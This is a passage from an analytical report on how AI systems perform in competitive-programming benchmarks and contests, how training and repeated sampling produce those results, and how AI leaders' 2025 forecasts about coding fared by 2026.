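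Comparing scores on older and newer problems is a rough check for memorisation. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark from the Chinese company ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, contains 400 problems from 2024 and 56 from early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 22.0 percent of the older problems and 8.0 percent of the newer ones, while o4-mini at its high reasoning setting solved 35.8 percent and 32.6 percent. Memorisation could explain these drops, but the 2025 problems may also have been harder, and 56 problems are too few to tell. Zou and colleagues, whose problems date from 2023 to 2025, found little relation between a model's performance and a problem's age or familiarity.

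Weak tests can inflate scores even when every problem is new. AetherCode criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on a few handwritten tests or on random changes to existing tests. But some older tests broke the rules of their own problems, so correct programs failed.

The developers of AetherCode collected more than 30,000 human solutions to its 456 problems, including at least five correct and 20 incorrect ones for each problem. They generated tests automatically, then had 67 experienced competitors write more to catch the incorrect solutions that still passed. The final tests accept every correct solution in the collection and reject every incorrect one. Earlier benchmarks did not meet this standard, but the check is partly circular because the competitors wrote tests to defeat the same solutions that the developers used to evaluate the tests. The tests may therefore miss mistakes that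 an AI system makes but nobody in the collection made.

The best model on AetherCode in 2025, o4-mini at its high setting, solved 35.5 percent of the problems on a single attempt. It solved 65.3 percent of the easy ones and 3.8 percent of the 20 that no human contestant had solved. These scores may be too low because the developers limited each answer to 32,768 tokens (short pieces of text). On Zheng and colleagues' problems, o4-mini used about 24,000 tokens on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 35,000, so the limit probably cut off many attempts at hard problems.

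LiveOIBench contains 403 problems from 72 contests in 14 informatics olympiads and uses the official tests, so none had to be invented. The organisers also publish subtask scores and rankings, which let Zou and colleagues rank each of 34 models among the people who took the same contest. GPT-5 did best, outperforming 81.76 percent of contestants on average and scoring high enough for a gold medal in half of the contests.

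The average is well below the 98th percentile that OpenAI's system reached at the IOI in the same year. The two results could both be correct, since OpenAI chose its own system and procedure for one contest, while Zou and colleagues gave the publicly available model eight attempts per problem at dozens of contests.

### The gap to elite humans in mid-2025

The best-known argument that AI systems were still far behind the top programmers came from Zheng and colleagues in mid-2025. Their benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, then contained 584 problems, mostly from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI. They classed problems with a difficulty rating of up to 2000 as easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 as medium, and those above 3000 as hard. On a single attempt without tools, o4-mini at its high setting solved 83.1 percent of the easy problems and 53.5 percent of the medium ones. None of the 20 models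 they tested solved any hard problems.

Medallists from international contests labelled every problem by the kind of thinking it requires. In a knowledge-heavy problem, the main difficulty is knowing and correctly implementing a standard technique. One example gives two strings of zeros and ones and asks how few digits of the shorter string must change for it to appear inside the longer one. Comparing the strings at every position takes too long, but a contestant who knows the fast Fourier transform, a method from signal processing, can count the mismatches at all positions at once.

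Logic-heavy problems require a long but fairly systematic derivation, while observation-heavy problems become simple once the contestant notices something. In one observation-heavy problem, Alice and Bob take turns painting two adjacent cells white in a row of red and blue cells. Alice's pair must include a red cell and Bob's a blue one, and the first player who cannot move loses. The program must determine who wins if both play perfectly. The player with more cells of their own colour always wins. If the numbers are equal, only the lengths of the stretches with alternating colours matter, and calculating small cases by brute force reveals a pattern that repeats every 34 cells. A contestant who has noticed this can write the program in about 20 lines.

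The models did best on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy problems. On several kinds of observation-heavy problem, most models had ratings below 1500. Extended reasoning also helped least on these. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 rated nearly 1,400 points higher than its non-reasoning counterpart, V3, on combinatorics problems, but its gain on game theory was among its smallest. Multiple attempts helped with some observation-heavy problems, probably because a model can guess the right pattern by luck.

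The medallists also compared 125 failed submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 from people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in algorithmic logic than the people did, and 25 fewer in implementation. Zheng and colleagues concluded that strong contest results came largely from precise coding and tool use, "not superior reasoning".

Part of this gap came from the test conditions. o3-mini's programs failed on the example printed in the problem statement in 45 more cases than the humans' programs did. Human contestants can run that example before submitting, but o3-mini could not run code. Zheng and colleagues expected models with tools to make far fewer of these errors. Withholding tools is reasonable for studying a model's unaided reasoning, but it makes the comparison with human contestants less fair.

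The score of zero on hard problems also depended on the small number of attempts allowed. OpenAI had already reported that o3 solved three problems rated above 3000. On those three, between 3 and 12 percent of its programs were correct, so a single attempt would usually have failed. Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini up to ten attempts per problem, and it still solved no hard ones, but o3 had 1,162 programs to choose from. Both findings can be right, because the models could solve problems of this difficulty occasionally but not reliably.

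*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), published in the same month, concluded by contrast that the best models rivalled top human competitors. It compared models' scores with past medal cutoffs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the silver standard on one year's IOI problems and bronze on five others. These results showed that models had reached the standard of medal winners, which is well below that of the best competitors. A contestant can win a medal without solving the hardest problems, so the results are compatible with a score of zero on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier.

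### What survived of the 2025 diagnosis

AI systems won live contests in 2025 and 2026, so the claim that they could not solve the hardest contest problems is now out of date. The claim that they were better at coding than at finding ideas stayed true for longer, at least for the strongest models.

*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy et al., 2026) tested it more directly by separating the two steps. The study used 83 problems from seven university-level contests. Each problem had an editorial, which is an explanation of the solution written by someone who had set or tested the problem. The researchers asked 19 models to solve each problem in three ways: directly, after writing their own editorial, and after reading the expert-written one.

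GPT-5 solved 67.5 percent of the problems directly, 68.7 percent after writing its own editorial, and 83.1 percent with the expert's editorial. Being given the right idea therefore eliminated almost half of its failures. On the hardest third of the problems, its score rose from 37.9 to 62.1 percent.

Most of the other models were much worse at using the idea. The average score across all 19 models rose only from 23.2 to 37.7 percent, and Hadhoud and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to implementation. The medallists found that implementation was a strength, but they compared o3-mini with people of similar rating, who also make coding mistakes, while Hadhoud and colleagues counted every failure after a model had read the solution. Some of those failures may still be failures of reasoning, since an editorial written for experienced competitors can leave out steps that a model has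 to work out.

The models also remained weak on interactive problems. LiveCodeBench Pro had only 21 such problems, and o4-mini's rating on them was around 1500. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 322. In a simple example, the judge has a hidden list of eight zeros and ones, and the program must find the position of the third zero. The program can query only the sum of consecutive entries. If the first four entries add up to 1, three of them are zeros, so the third zero must be among them. Each well-chosen query roughly halves the number of possible positions, so three queries are enough. A program that checks the entries one by one may run out of queries.

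Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, the strongest of the models that Li, Shen and colleagues tested, solved 55.4 and 54.2 percent of the problems on a single attempt. On the hard problems, they solved 36.7 and 34.0 percent with one attempt and 59.7 and 49.2 percent with five. About three in five of their failed programs followed the judge's rules but gave a wrong answer. Most of the others either broke the rules for communicating with the judge or made too many queries.

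Interactive problems resemble research in that the program must gather information with a limited number of queries. But the model writes the whole query strategy in advance, and the problem setter limits the kinds of queries allowed. A high score would show that a model can design an efficient search, which is only a small part of choosing experiments.

Several benchmarks have since lost much of their value for comparing the best models. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a results page from a company that tests AI models, lists a top score of 90.52 percent on the older and easier benchmark that LiveCodeBench Pro is named after. The company no longer runs that benchmark on new models. LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Pro* lists a rating of 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the newer benchmark, compared with 2116 for the best model in the original study. This is weak evidence, because the page covers only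 three models and links to the paper on the older benchmark. The rating also doesn't show how many hard problems the model solved.

The newest results are on olympiad problems. As of 29 October 2026, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 100 percent on the 18 problems from three years of the IOI, including 2026. A perfect score on the 2026 problems is 600 points, and the best human in the live contest scored 498.27. The models could compile and test programs but had no internet access. Unlike human contestants, they did not see their scores on the official tests while they worked.

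Vals AI included the 2026 problems to check for contamination, and states that they came out too late for these models to train on them. The olympiad took place in August, so the interval was short, but full marks on the newest set make memorisation an unlikely explanation.

The benchmark can no longer distinguish the two leading models or measure their further progress. It still separates other models, including some from the same developer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, for example, scores 82.61 percent, while its GPT-6 Luna scores 55.56 percent.

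## How training and computing power produce contest results

Developers can improve a contest system in two ways. Training makes each program the model writes more likely to be correct. Test-time compute, the computing power used while answering, lets the system write more programs and choose better among them. The systems described here use both. Between 2022 and 2026, the number of programs they wrote per problem fell from as many as a million to around a thousand, largely because training had made each program far more likely to be correct.

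### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each program a model writes for a problem has an independent 1 percent chance of being correct, the chance that 200 programs are all wrong is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore about 87 percent.

Generating a correct program helps only if the system can recognise it. If 1 percent of the generated programs are correct and the contest allows ten submissions, ten random picks have a 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent, chance of including a correct one. If a filter first removes nine in ten of the wrong programs and keeps all the correct ones, about one in eleven of the remaining programs is correct, and ten random picks from them succeed 62 percent of the time.

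The 1 percent has to be the model's success rate on that particular problem, not an average across problems. A model that solves half of the problems 2 percent of the time and can't solve the other half at all also averages 1 percent. With 200 attempts at each problem, it writes a correct program for only 49 percent of them, because extra attempts don't help with the half it can't solve.

Li, Choi and colleagues introduced a measure that separates the ability to write a correct program from the ability to recognize one. They write n@k for the share of problems that a system solves when it writes k programs per problem and submits n of them. If n equals k, the system submits every program and doesn't have to choose. The difference between that score and the score with ten submissions is the share of problems for which the system wrote a correct program but failed to select it.

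### AlphaCode's million programs

DeepMind trained AlphaCode, its 2022 system, first on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on contest problems with human solutions. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs per problem and ran them on the example inputs in the problem statement. Most failed, and discarding them left thousands, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Competitive Coder*.

A second model then wrote 50 new inputs. AlphaCode didn't have the correct outputs for these, but programs that gave the same outputs on all 50 were probably doing the same thing, so it grouped them. It submitted one program from each of the ten largest groups, which avoided wasting submissions on near-duplicates. Choosing large groups is also reasonable because correct programs must agree with one another, while incorrect ones can fail in many ways. With at most ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode solved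 34.2 percent of the problems that Li, Choi and colleagues had held back for testing.

In *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought AlphaCode's result astonishing but saw a good deal of "monkeys typing Hamlet" in it. He expected the number of programs needed to grow exponentially with their length. AlphaCode needed a million attempts to solve a third of problems with solutions of about 20 lines. If each 20 lines multiplies the attempts by a million, a 200-line program would take 10^60 of them. He also pointed out that the system depended completely on the example inputs and outputs. He estimated that without them its success rate would drop by a factor of about 100, whereas most human contestants would manage with a little more work.

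The exponential forecast assumed that the model would stay about as good at writing each line. At first, developers did rely on generating many programs. AlphaCode's successor, AlphaCode 2, learned from about 15,000 problems and 30 million human solutions, and still wrote up to a million programs per problem, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode2 Tech Report* (2023). Later models, trained to reason at length before answering, no longer needed to write so many programs. Davis's other objection has held up better, because every later system also needs some way to test its programs before submitting them.

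### From a hand-built pipeline to self-checking

OpenAI made o1-ioi by training its o1 model further on hard programming problems with reinforcement learning. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes in detail the selection procedure that engineers built around the model for the IOI.

The procedure split each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each one. The model also wrote programs that generate random inputs and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The procedure kept 256 inputs that at least three quarters of these checkers accepted, and grouped the 10,000 programs by their outputs on those inputs, as AlphaCode had done. It scored each group using a learned estimate of program quality and any failures on the available tests. Starting with the hardest subtask, it submitted the best program from the best group,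 and lowered that group's score after each submission. After solving an easier subtask, it could discard programs for harder ones if they gave different answers than the accepted solution on the easier inputs.

The selection procedure added 57 points, raising o1-ioi's score to 213 from the 156 that fifty randomly chosen programs would have scored on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362 without any selection, so the procedure gained only about a quarter of the points that better selection could have added.

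OpenAI trained the later model o3 with much more reinforcement learning and gave it no hand-built procedure of this kind. During training, o3 developed its own checking method. When a fast program is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second, slow but simple program, runs both on small inputs and compares the answers. For the problem "Backspace", the slow program could try every choice of Backspaces, because a string of ten letters has only 1,024. If the two programs disagree on any short string, one of them is wrong, probably the fast one. In the example OpenAI published, o3 tests its solution this way on random strings of up to four letters.

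With 50 submissions, o3 scored well enough for a gold medal on the same olympiad problems, and OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning had made the hand-built procedure unnecessary. That fairly describes what happened, but the comparison does not isolate the cause, because the version of o3 tested had more training and more recent data than o1-ioi. OpenAI also still used a simple rule to choose among about a thousand programs per problem.

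Tossaporn Saengja, a former IOI bronze medallist who has coached contestants, suggested a link between the two results in *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*. Saengja thought the score with 10,000 submissions meant that the solutions were already in the model, and that reinforcement learning then brought them out. This fits the arithmetic above, since raising the success rate on a problem from 0.01 percent to 5 percent cuts the search from 10,000 programs to a few dozen. Saengja also guessed that a model could reach the same level more easily by learning from worked solutions.

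### GenCorrect and the value of each stage

Ficek and colleagues at Nvidia have published the clearest breakdown of where a model's contest points come from. Their smaller model, Nano-CC, has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 3 billion at a time. They measured its score on the 2025 IOI problems after each stage of development. The gold medal cutoff that year was 438.3 points.

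| Stage | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 130 |
| After supervised fine-tuning, one attempt | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 |
| With GenCorrect, 50 submissions per problem | 468 |

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce examples. Here the examples were 1.2 million solutions, with their reasoning, written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of them show DeepSeek-V4-Flash improving an earlier solution, as Nano-CC must later do in GenCorrect.

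GenCorrect runs in five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 candidate programs for a problem, and the system chooses ten to submit. It starts with one promising program and repeatedly adds the one least like any already chosen. Suppose it has chosen A and B. Program C has a similarity of 0.9 to A and 0.2 to B, while D has 0.5 to both. The system chooses D because C nearly duplicates A. Once it has ten programs, it groups each candidate with whichever of the ten it most resembles, then submits the most promising program from each group.

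After each round, the system records its best score so far on every subtask. It gives the model this record and three earlier programs, chosen to preserve what already works, help with the subtasks still missing points and keep the approaches varied. The model then writes another 200 candidate programs. Five rounds of ten submissions use up the 50 that the IOI allows.

Nano-CC averaged 360.6 points after the first round and 468.2 after the fifth. The score would have been 461 if the judge had graded 200 separate attempts and counted the best result on every subtask. Careful selection and feedback therefore earned as many points with 50 submissions as unlimited grading would have earned from one batch of 200 attempts.

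GenCorrect contributed the largest gain in the table, but it depended on the training. The original model reached only 272 points with 200 graded attempts per problem, less than the trained model scored on a single attempt.

Reinforcement learning added just 11 points. Ficek and colleagues used a common method, GRPO, in which the model made 16 attempts at each problem and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. An attempt earned a reward of 1 for full marks and 0 for anything less. If all 16 attempts fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. When each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, all 16 fail 85 percent of the time. The reward also came only at the end of an attempt, which could run to 255,000 tokens, and didn't show which steps had helped.

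Saengja's guess about worked solutions looks right for Nano-CC, but only because the stronger DeepSeek model was available to write them. On a single attempt at the IOI problems, the DeepSeek model earned 55.3 percent of the points, and Nano-CC earned 48.5 percent after all its training. Learning from a stronger model explains how a small model can catch up with fewer resources, but not how the best models got ahead.

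The systems differ greatly in how many programs they write and how they choose among them:

| System | Programs per problem | Submissions | Basis of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | Up to 1,000,000 | 10 | Example tests, then groups with the same outputs |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | 50 | Groups ranked by tests and a learned score |
| o3 | 1,024 | 50 | Most computing power used |
| GenCorrect | Up to 1,000 over five rounds | 50 | Dissimilar programs, then feedback from the judge |

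A system that generates fewer programs can still use as much computing if each attempt is longer. Nvidia's larger model produces 84,000 to 90,000 tokens per attempt on average, most of them reasoning, so a thousand attempts at one problem take nearly 90 million tokens.

### GrandCode's division of labour

GrandCode's developers report that it won three Codeforces rounds in March 2026. The system divides the work among several models. A large model reasons about the problem and writes candidate programs, a smaller one proposes conjectures, and another condenses reasoning that has grown too long. Another component writes tests meant to break the candidate programs.

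In one problem, for example, the conjecture is that a key quantity equals the largest distance between the first and last appearance of any value in a list. GrandCode computes the true answer for many small lists by brute force and compares it with the formula's result. If the formula fails on a list, the model receives that list and revises its conjecture. Once a conjecture passes every test, it goes to the main model as a hint.

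Because a true conjecture can still be useless, Li, Sun and colleagues also reward the smaller model according to how much better the main model does when given the conjecture as a hint. This reward trains a modest version of a skill that researchers need, proposing ideas worth following up. GrandCode can learn it because a computer can grade the main model's programs with and without the conjecture.

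Results also depend on the tests a system uses to check its programs. On 50 Codeforces problems, 42 of the programs that passed GrandCode's basic tests also passed the official ones. The number rose to 48 after GrandCode added inputs on which rival programs gave different outputs, and others aimed at suspected bugs. It solved the last two problems only after using the results of rejected submissions to write more tests.

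Li, Sun and colleagues also had to deal with delayed rewards. GrandCode may write, test and fix a program several times before it gets a final result, and compiling and running a program can take over a minute. By then, training on other problems has changed the model, so the early steps came from an older version. The team's method, Agentic GRPO, updates the model as soon as a stage has its own result and corrects the update once the final result arrives. If a first draft earns 0.2 and the finished program earns 1.0, the first update uses 0.2 and the correction uses the remaining 0.8. In practice, the method rescales both figures by comparison with other attempts, so they do not add up exactly.

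When GrandCode fails to solve a contest problem directly, it keeps training on that problem during the contest. It adjusts a small set of extra parameters for that problem alone and gradually shifts the goal from a good average result to a good best result. A strategy that always scores 0.6 has a better average than one that scores 1 on a fifth of its attempts and 0 on the rest, but only the second ever gets full marks.

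On a benchmark of 100 problems, the original Qwen model solved 64. Training on worked solutions from other companies' models raised the total to 73, and adding the summarising model lowered it to 72. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 81, and training on the individual problem raised it to 85. Of the 20 hardest problems, reinforcement learning increased the number solved from 7 to 13. These are the developers' own figures for a small benchmark, and they do not separate the effect of Agentic GRPO from that of the other reinforcement learning.

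Reinforcement learning helped GrandCode far more than Nano-CC, possibly because GrandCode had already come closer to matching its teachers. Its main teachers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 75 and 73 of the same 100 problems, so it had little left to learn by copying them. To improve further, it needed a source of information other than the teachers, and the tests provided one.

### Evidence that the skill carries over

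Optimists about AI research have two reasons to care about this history. Training a model on contest problems might make it better at other work, and developers might apply the same training method directly to research.

OpenAI argued in a 2025 paper that better reasoning also helps outside contests. It gave its models 65 programming projects from the company HackerRank, each spanning several files and supplied without example tests. The share solved on the first attempt rose from about 51 percent for GPT-4o to 64 percent for o1. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in existing software, o1-preview scored 8.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1.

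The figures support that conclusion, but they are weak evidence about the effect of contest training in particular. Each model differed from the one before in several ways, and OpenAI published few details of what o3 was trained on. Comparing o1 with o1-ioi, which was o1 with extra training on programming, would have been a better test, but the engineering results cover only the general models.

Two studies of small models come closer, because each compares a model before and after training on contest-style problems alone. In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,500 contest problems, to teach the models to keep checking their own programs even after the example tests had passed. They then tested the models on three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

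The newer version gained 6 to 8 percentage points on three sets of programming contest problems with one attempt per problem. In mathematics it gained 1 to 4 points, depending on the year. The older version gained less in programming and essentially nothing in mathematics.

Fu and colleagues describe the improvement in mathematics as substantial, but they base this mainly on results with up to 16 rounds of rechecking. In that setting, the older version scored about 7 points higher than on a single attempt. Much of that gain probably comes from the rechecking, because on one set of contest problems the newer version gained nearly 9 points from the same procedure before any of the special training.

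The other study, *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained a 7-billion-parameter model on contest-style problems and raised its score on the benchmark LiveCodeBench from 17.5 to 62.9 percent. The model also improved on a different kind of task, the basic programming tested by MBPP+, but by much less, from 62.7 to 71.8 percent. It is hard to say how much of this smaller gain came from the contest problems, because the model learned from long reasoning written by much stronger models and may have picked up general habits from it.

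Both studies therefore found some transfer, but it was much smaller than the improvement in contests. Mathematics competitions and basic programming are also closer to programming contests than research is. Wu and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not extend to work on large existing codebases, and Ficek and colleagues say theirs may not hold beyond competitive programming.

### Applying the same method to research

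The second hope is that developers could, in principle, train models directly on research tasks instead of waiting for contest skill to carry over. This hope is based on the change from o1-ioi, which used a procedure built around IOI subtasks that is useless elsewhere, to o3, which relied on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to grade them.

Sceptics can reply that contests are unusually well suited to training by reward. Grading is automatic and can give credit for partial success. Fu and colleagues compared ways of rewarding the newer Qwen model for programs that pass only some of the tests. The model scored 62.7 percent on one benchmark before training. Training raised the score to 64.2 percent when only complete success was rewarded, and to 68.2 percent when the reward was proportional to the share of tests passed, in order, before the first failure.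 Squaring that share, so that later tests counted for more, raised the score to 70.4 percent. A contest problem with dozens of tests allows this kind of adjustment, whereas a research project often ends with one ambiguous result.

Contest problems also have answers that a slow, brute-force program can find for small inputs. o3 and GrandCode use such programs to check their work without a judge. Research has a partial equivalent in small experiments, which need less computing power than large ones. These are a less reliable check than a brute-force program, which always gives the right answer for its small input, because a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

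Training also depends on the supply of practice problems. Nvidia's 22,000 problems come partly from two decades of competitions, and nobody has a comparable archive of research questions with known answers. Wu and colleagues report that even contest problems are becoming scarce as training data, so they had AI models write 200,000 new ones.

Because the new problems had no official answers, Wu and colleagues ran several AI-written solutions on each test input and took the most common output as correct. On existing problems with known answers, this method gave the right output 94.7 percent of the time when it used eight solutions per problem. Human reviewers examined 150 of the new problems and judged 90 percent of them well defined and 87.3 percent of the chosen solutions correct. The model trained on this material did better than one trained on a large collection of real problems, so developers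 do not necessarily need decades of archived problems.

The method has limits even in contests. Wu and colleagues discarded the 36.9 percent of problems on which GPT-5 failed every time, assuming they were badly posed. Some may have been sound problems that were too hard for GPT-5, and those would be the most useful to a leading model. The vote works because correct programs must produce the same output. If eight AI systems all predict that an untested idea will improve a language model, they may all be making the same mistake, and someone still has to run the experiment.

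The method is most promising for the parts of AI research that resemble a contest. GrandCode rewards a correct program according to how many times faster it runs than a brute-force solution, and an engineer could use nearly the same formula to train a model to speed up research code. Training on whole experiments would take too much machine time. Nvidia's reinforcement learning used 1,024 attempts per step, and the researchers kept the model from step 39, after nearly 40,000 attempts. If each attempt were a day-long experiment on one machine, the same training would take about 40,000 machine-days, or about 110 years on a single machine.

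## What developers forecast and what happened

By early 2025, leaders of AI companies could see how fast reinforcement learning was raising their models' contest scores, and several publicly predicted what would happen next. Most of the deadlines they gave have passed.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Test that could settle it | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, early 2025 | "Maybe" first among competitive programmers | End of 2025 | First place against the world's best, or a rating above every human's | Met at the ICPC, but not at AtCoder or on Codeforces |
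| Kevin Weil, OpenAI, spring 2025 | AI better than people at competitive coding | End of 2025 | The same, once someone names the benchmark | The same |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 10 March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code | June to September 2025 | AI's share of lines at a stated group of companies | Missed across the industry, probably missed at Anthropic |
| Amodei, same date | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | The same | Missed |
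| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, January 2025 | "Probably" an AI equal to a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | A trial on a mid-level engineer's real tasks | Never clearly tested |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI, 28 October 2025 | AI research interns | September 2026 | Research uplift above a threshold fixed in advance | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Pachocki, same date | A fully automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Independent review of whole projects | Open |

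### First place by the end of 2025

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his forecast in a talk at the University of Tokyo. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning may bring "new scientific knowledge"*, he said that the company's first reasoning model had ranked about 1,000,000th among the world's competitive programmers and that o3 ranked 175th. He said an internal model was at "around 50" and added that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

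o3's 175th place came from a comparison of ratings, not from a contest. Zvi's *o3 oh my* quotes the comparison, in which o3's estimated Codeforces rating matched that of the 175th-best human. OpenAI first gave the estimate as 2727 and later as 2724.

Ranks make o3 look closer to first place than it was. Benq, the top-rated player in April 2026, was 1,068 points above o3, so climbing the last 174 places required about as large an improvement as the 1,051-point gain from o1 to o3. OpenAI had announced those two models only three months apart, which makes the forecast bold but not absurd.

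Altman didn't specify which contest his model had to win. OpenAI's ICPC win in September 2025 supports his forecast, though the opponents were students. At the AtCoder finals two months earlier, OpenAI came second in the heuristic division and did not enter the algorithm division, which does not support the forecast. It won both divisions in July 2026, about half a year after Altman's deadline.

Altman's ranks were based on Codeforces ratings, and no published estimate for an AI model had reached the top by the end of 2025. Even Google's 3455, from February 2026, was well below Benq's rating. OpenAI may have had a better model in private, as it did when Altman spoke, but outsiders can't count unpublished results. Altman also said "maybe" and gave no probability, so a strict scorer could not mark him wrong on any of these measures.

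Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, sounded more certain. On the podcast *Overpowered* in spring 2025, he said that 2025 would be the year when, "at least by the competitive coding benchmark, AI becomes better", according to Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil*. He did not say whether he meant better than most human competitors, whom o3 had already passed, or better than the very best, in which case the verdict is the same as for Altman. One win is not enough to show that AI has pulled ahead for good, and the evidence for that is better from July 2026 onwards. Understanding AI judged that the 2026 AtCoder finals were probably the last at which people had a realistic chance.

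Weil was answering a broader question from one of the hosts, Varun Mayya, who had asked when AI would fully automate the writing of functional code and mentioned an expectation from Anthropic of 99 percent by 2027. Weil said he would be surprised if it took that long. He argued that coding ability improves as reasoning models do, because good code requires reasoning, and he cited contest rankings as evidence of the improvement. Whether gains in contests carry over to working software is in dispute, and he offered no separate evidence that they do.

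### Ninety percent of whose code?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his forecast in an interview on 10 March 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought the world was three to six months from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He also said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it, though retellings often omit the "may".

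They also tend to leave out what Amodei said next, which was that programmers would still have to decide what an application should do, settle the overall design, make the code work with other people's and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as people were needed for those tasks, but he thought AI would eventually take them over too.

He did not say whose code he meant. Across the industry, the forecast failed by a wide margin. When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F and estimated from surveys that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is poor evidence, but other figures are similar. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*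 reports that developers surveyed in late 2025 by the software company BairesDev put the AI-assisted share of their code at 23.5 percent on average, though "AI-assisted" is a looser standard than "AI-written". In January, Fortune (2026) put the share at 20 to 40 percent for most businesses other than Anthropic.

The more favourable reading limits the forecast to Anthropic, where whether it came true depends on what counts as code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written a little over seven months after the forecast, drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote about half of merged code, meaning code that engineers accept into a shared codebase. A minority of teams were near 90 percent. If all code that was at all useful is counted, including scripts run once and thrown away, the company-wide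 share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50.

Amodei himself switched between these measures. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. A month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, which was the answer journalists reported. When Benioff asked whether that meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

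The twelve-month forecast is easier to judge. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had not written any code himself for more than two months. Across the company, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of merged code in May 2026, two months after the deadline, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That is a large increase from the low single digits of early 2025, but it is less than the "essentially all" that was forecast.

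Even a correct forecast about lines of code would be weak evidence about productivity. Suppose an engineer writes 1,000 lines a week, as before, while an AI system adds 9,000 lines of charts and test scripts that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 90 percent of the code, but the engineer's original work is going no faster. Partly for this reason, Redwood Research guessed that a 90 percent share would less than double engineers' productivity. A reader objected that the gain could be that small only if the quality of merged code had fallen sharply. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, lists low-value code that is easy to produce among the reasons Anthropic's output of code could overstate its gain in research.

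In an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel remarked that compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the lines that a computer runs. Amodei agreed that lines of code were "a very weak criterion". He said the forecast had come true "at least at some places" and complained that people had taken it to mean that 90 percent of software engineers would lose their jobs. He placed several other claims between those two, such as AI doing 90 percent of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers and testing features.

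In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such forecasts, Taylor marked this one "False in the relevant sense" because lines of code are not a relevant measure. That seems too harsh, since the speaker had listed the work that would remain for programmers. But he had forecast little on any measure that matters to the pace of research.

### An AI engineer at Meta

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025). He said it would be very expensive to run at first. In a longer quotation in Sportskeeda, he said AI would write much of the code in Meta's apps only "over time". His forecast for 2025 was therefore that such a system would exist, not that it would replace anyone, although Sportskeeda reported that companies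 would start replacing employees that year.

Meta could have tested this forecast by randomly assigning half of several months' mid-level engineering tasks to the AI system and the rest to mid-level engineers. It could then have compared how much of the work reviewers accepted and how many hours senior colleagues spent explaining and correcting it. Those hours matter because mid-level engineers differ from junior ones mainly in needing less supervision. No public test of this kind appears to exist. Without one, the forecast is close to unfalsifiable, because it contains "probably", "effectively" and "sort of" in one sentence.

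Zuckerberg made a more measurable forecast on 29 April 2025, in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview titled *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months* (2025). His forecast, as Taylor quotes it, was narrower than the title. Speaking about Meta's internal coding agents, he guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code "going toward these efforts", not counting autocomplete. That window runs from late April to late October 2026. The forecast can be checked only if Meta publishes AI's share of merged code and says which projects it counted.

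### OpenAI's research targets

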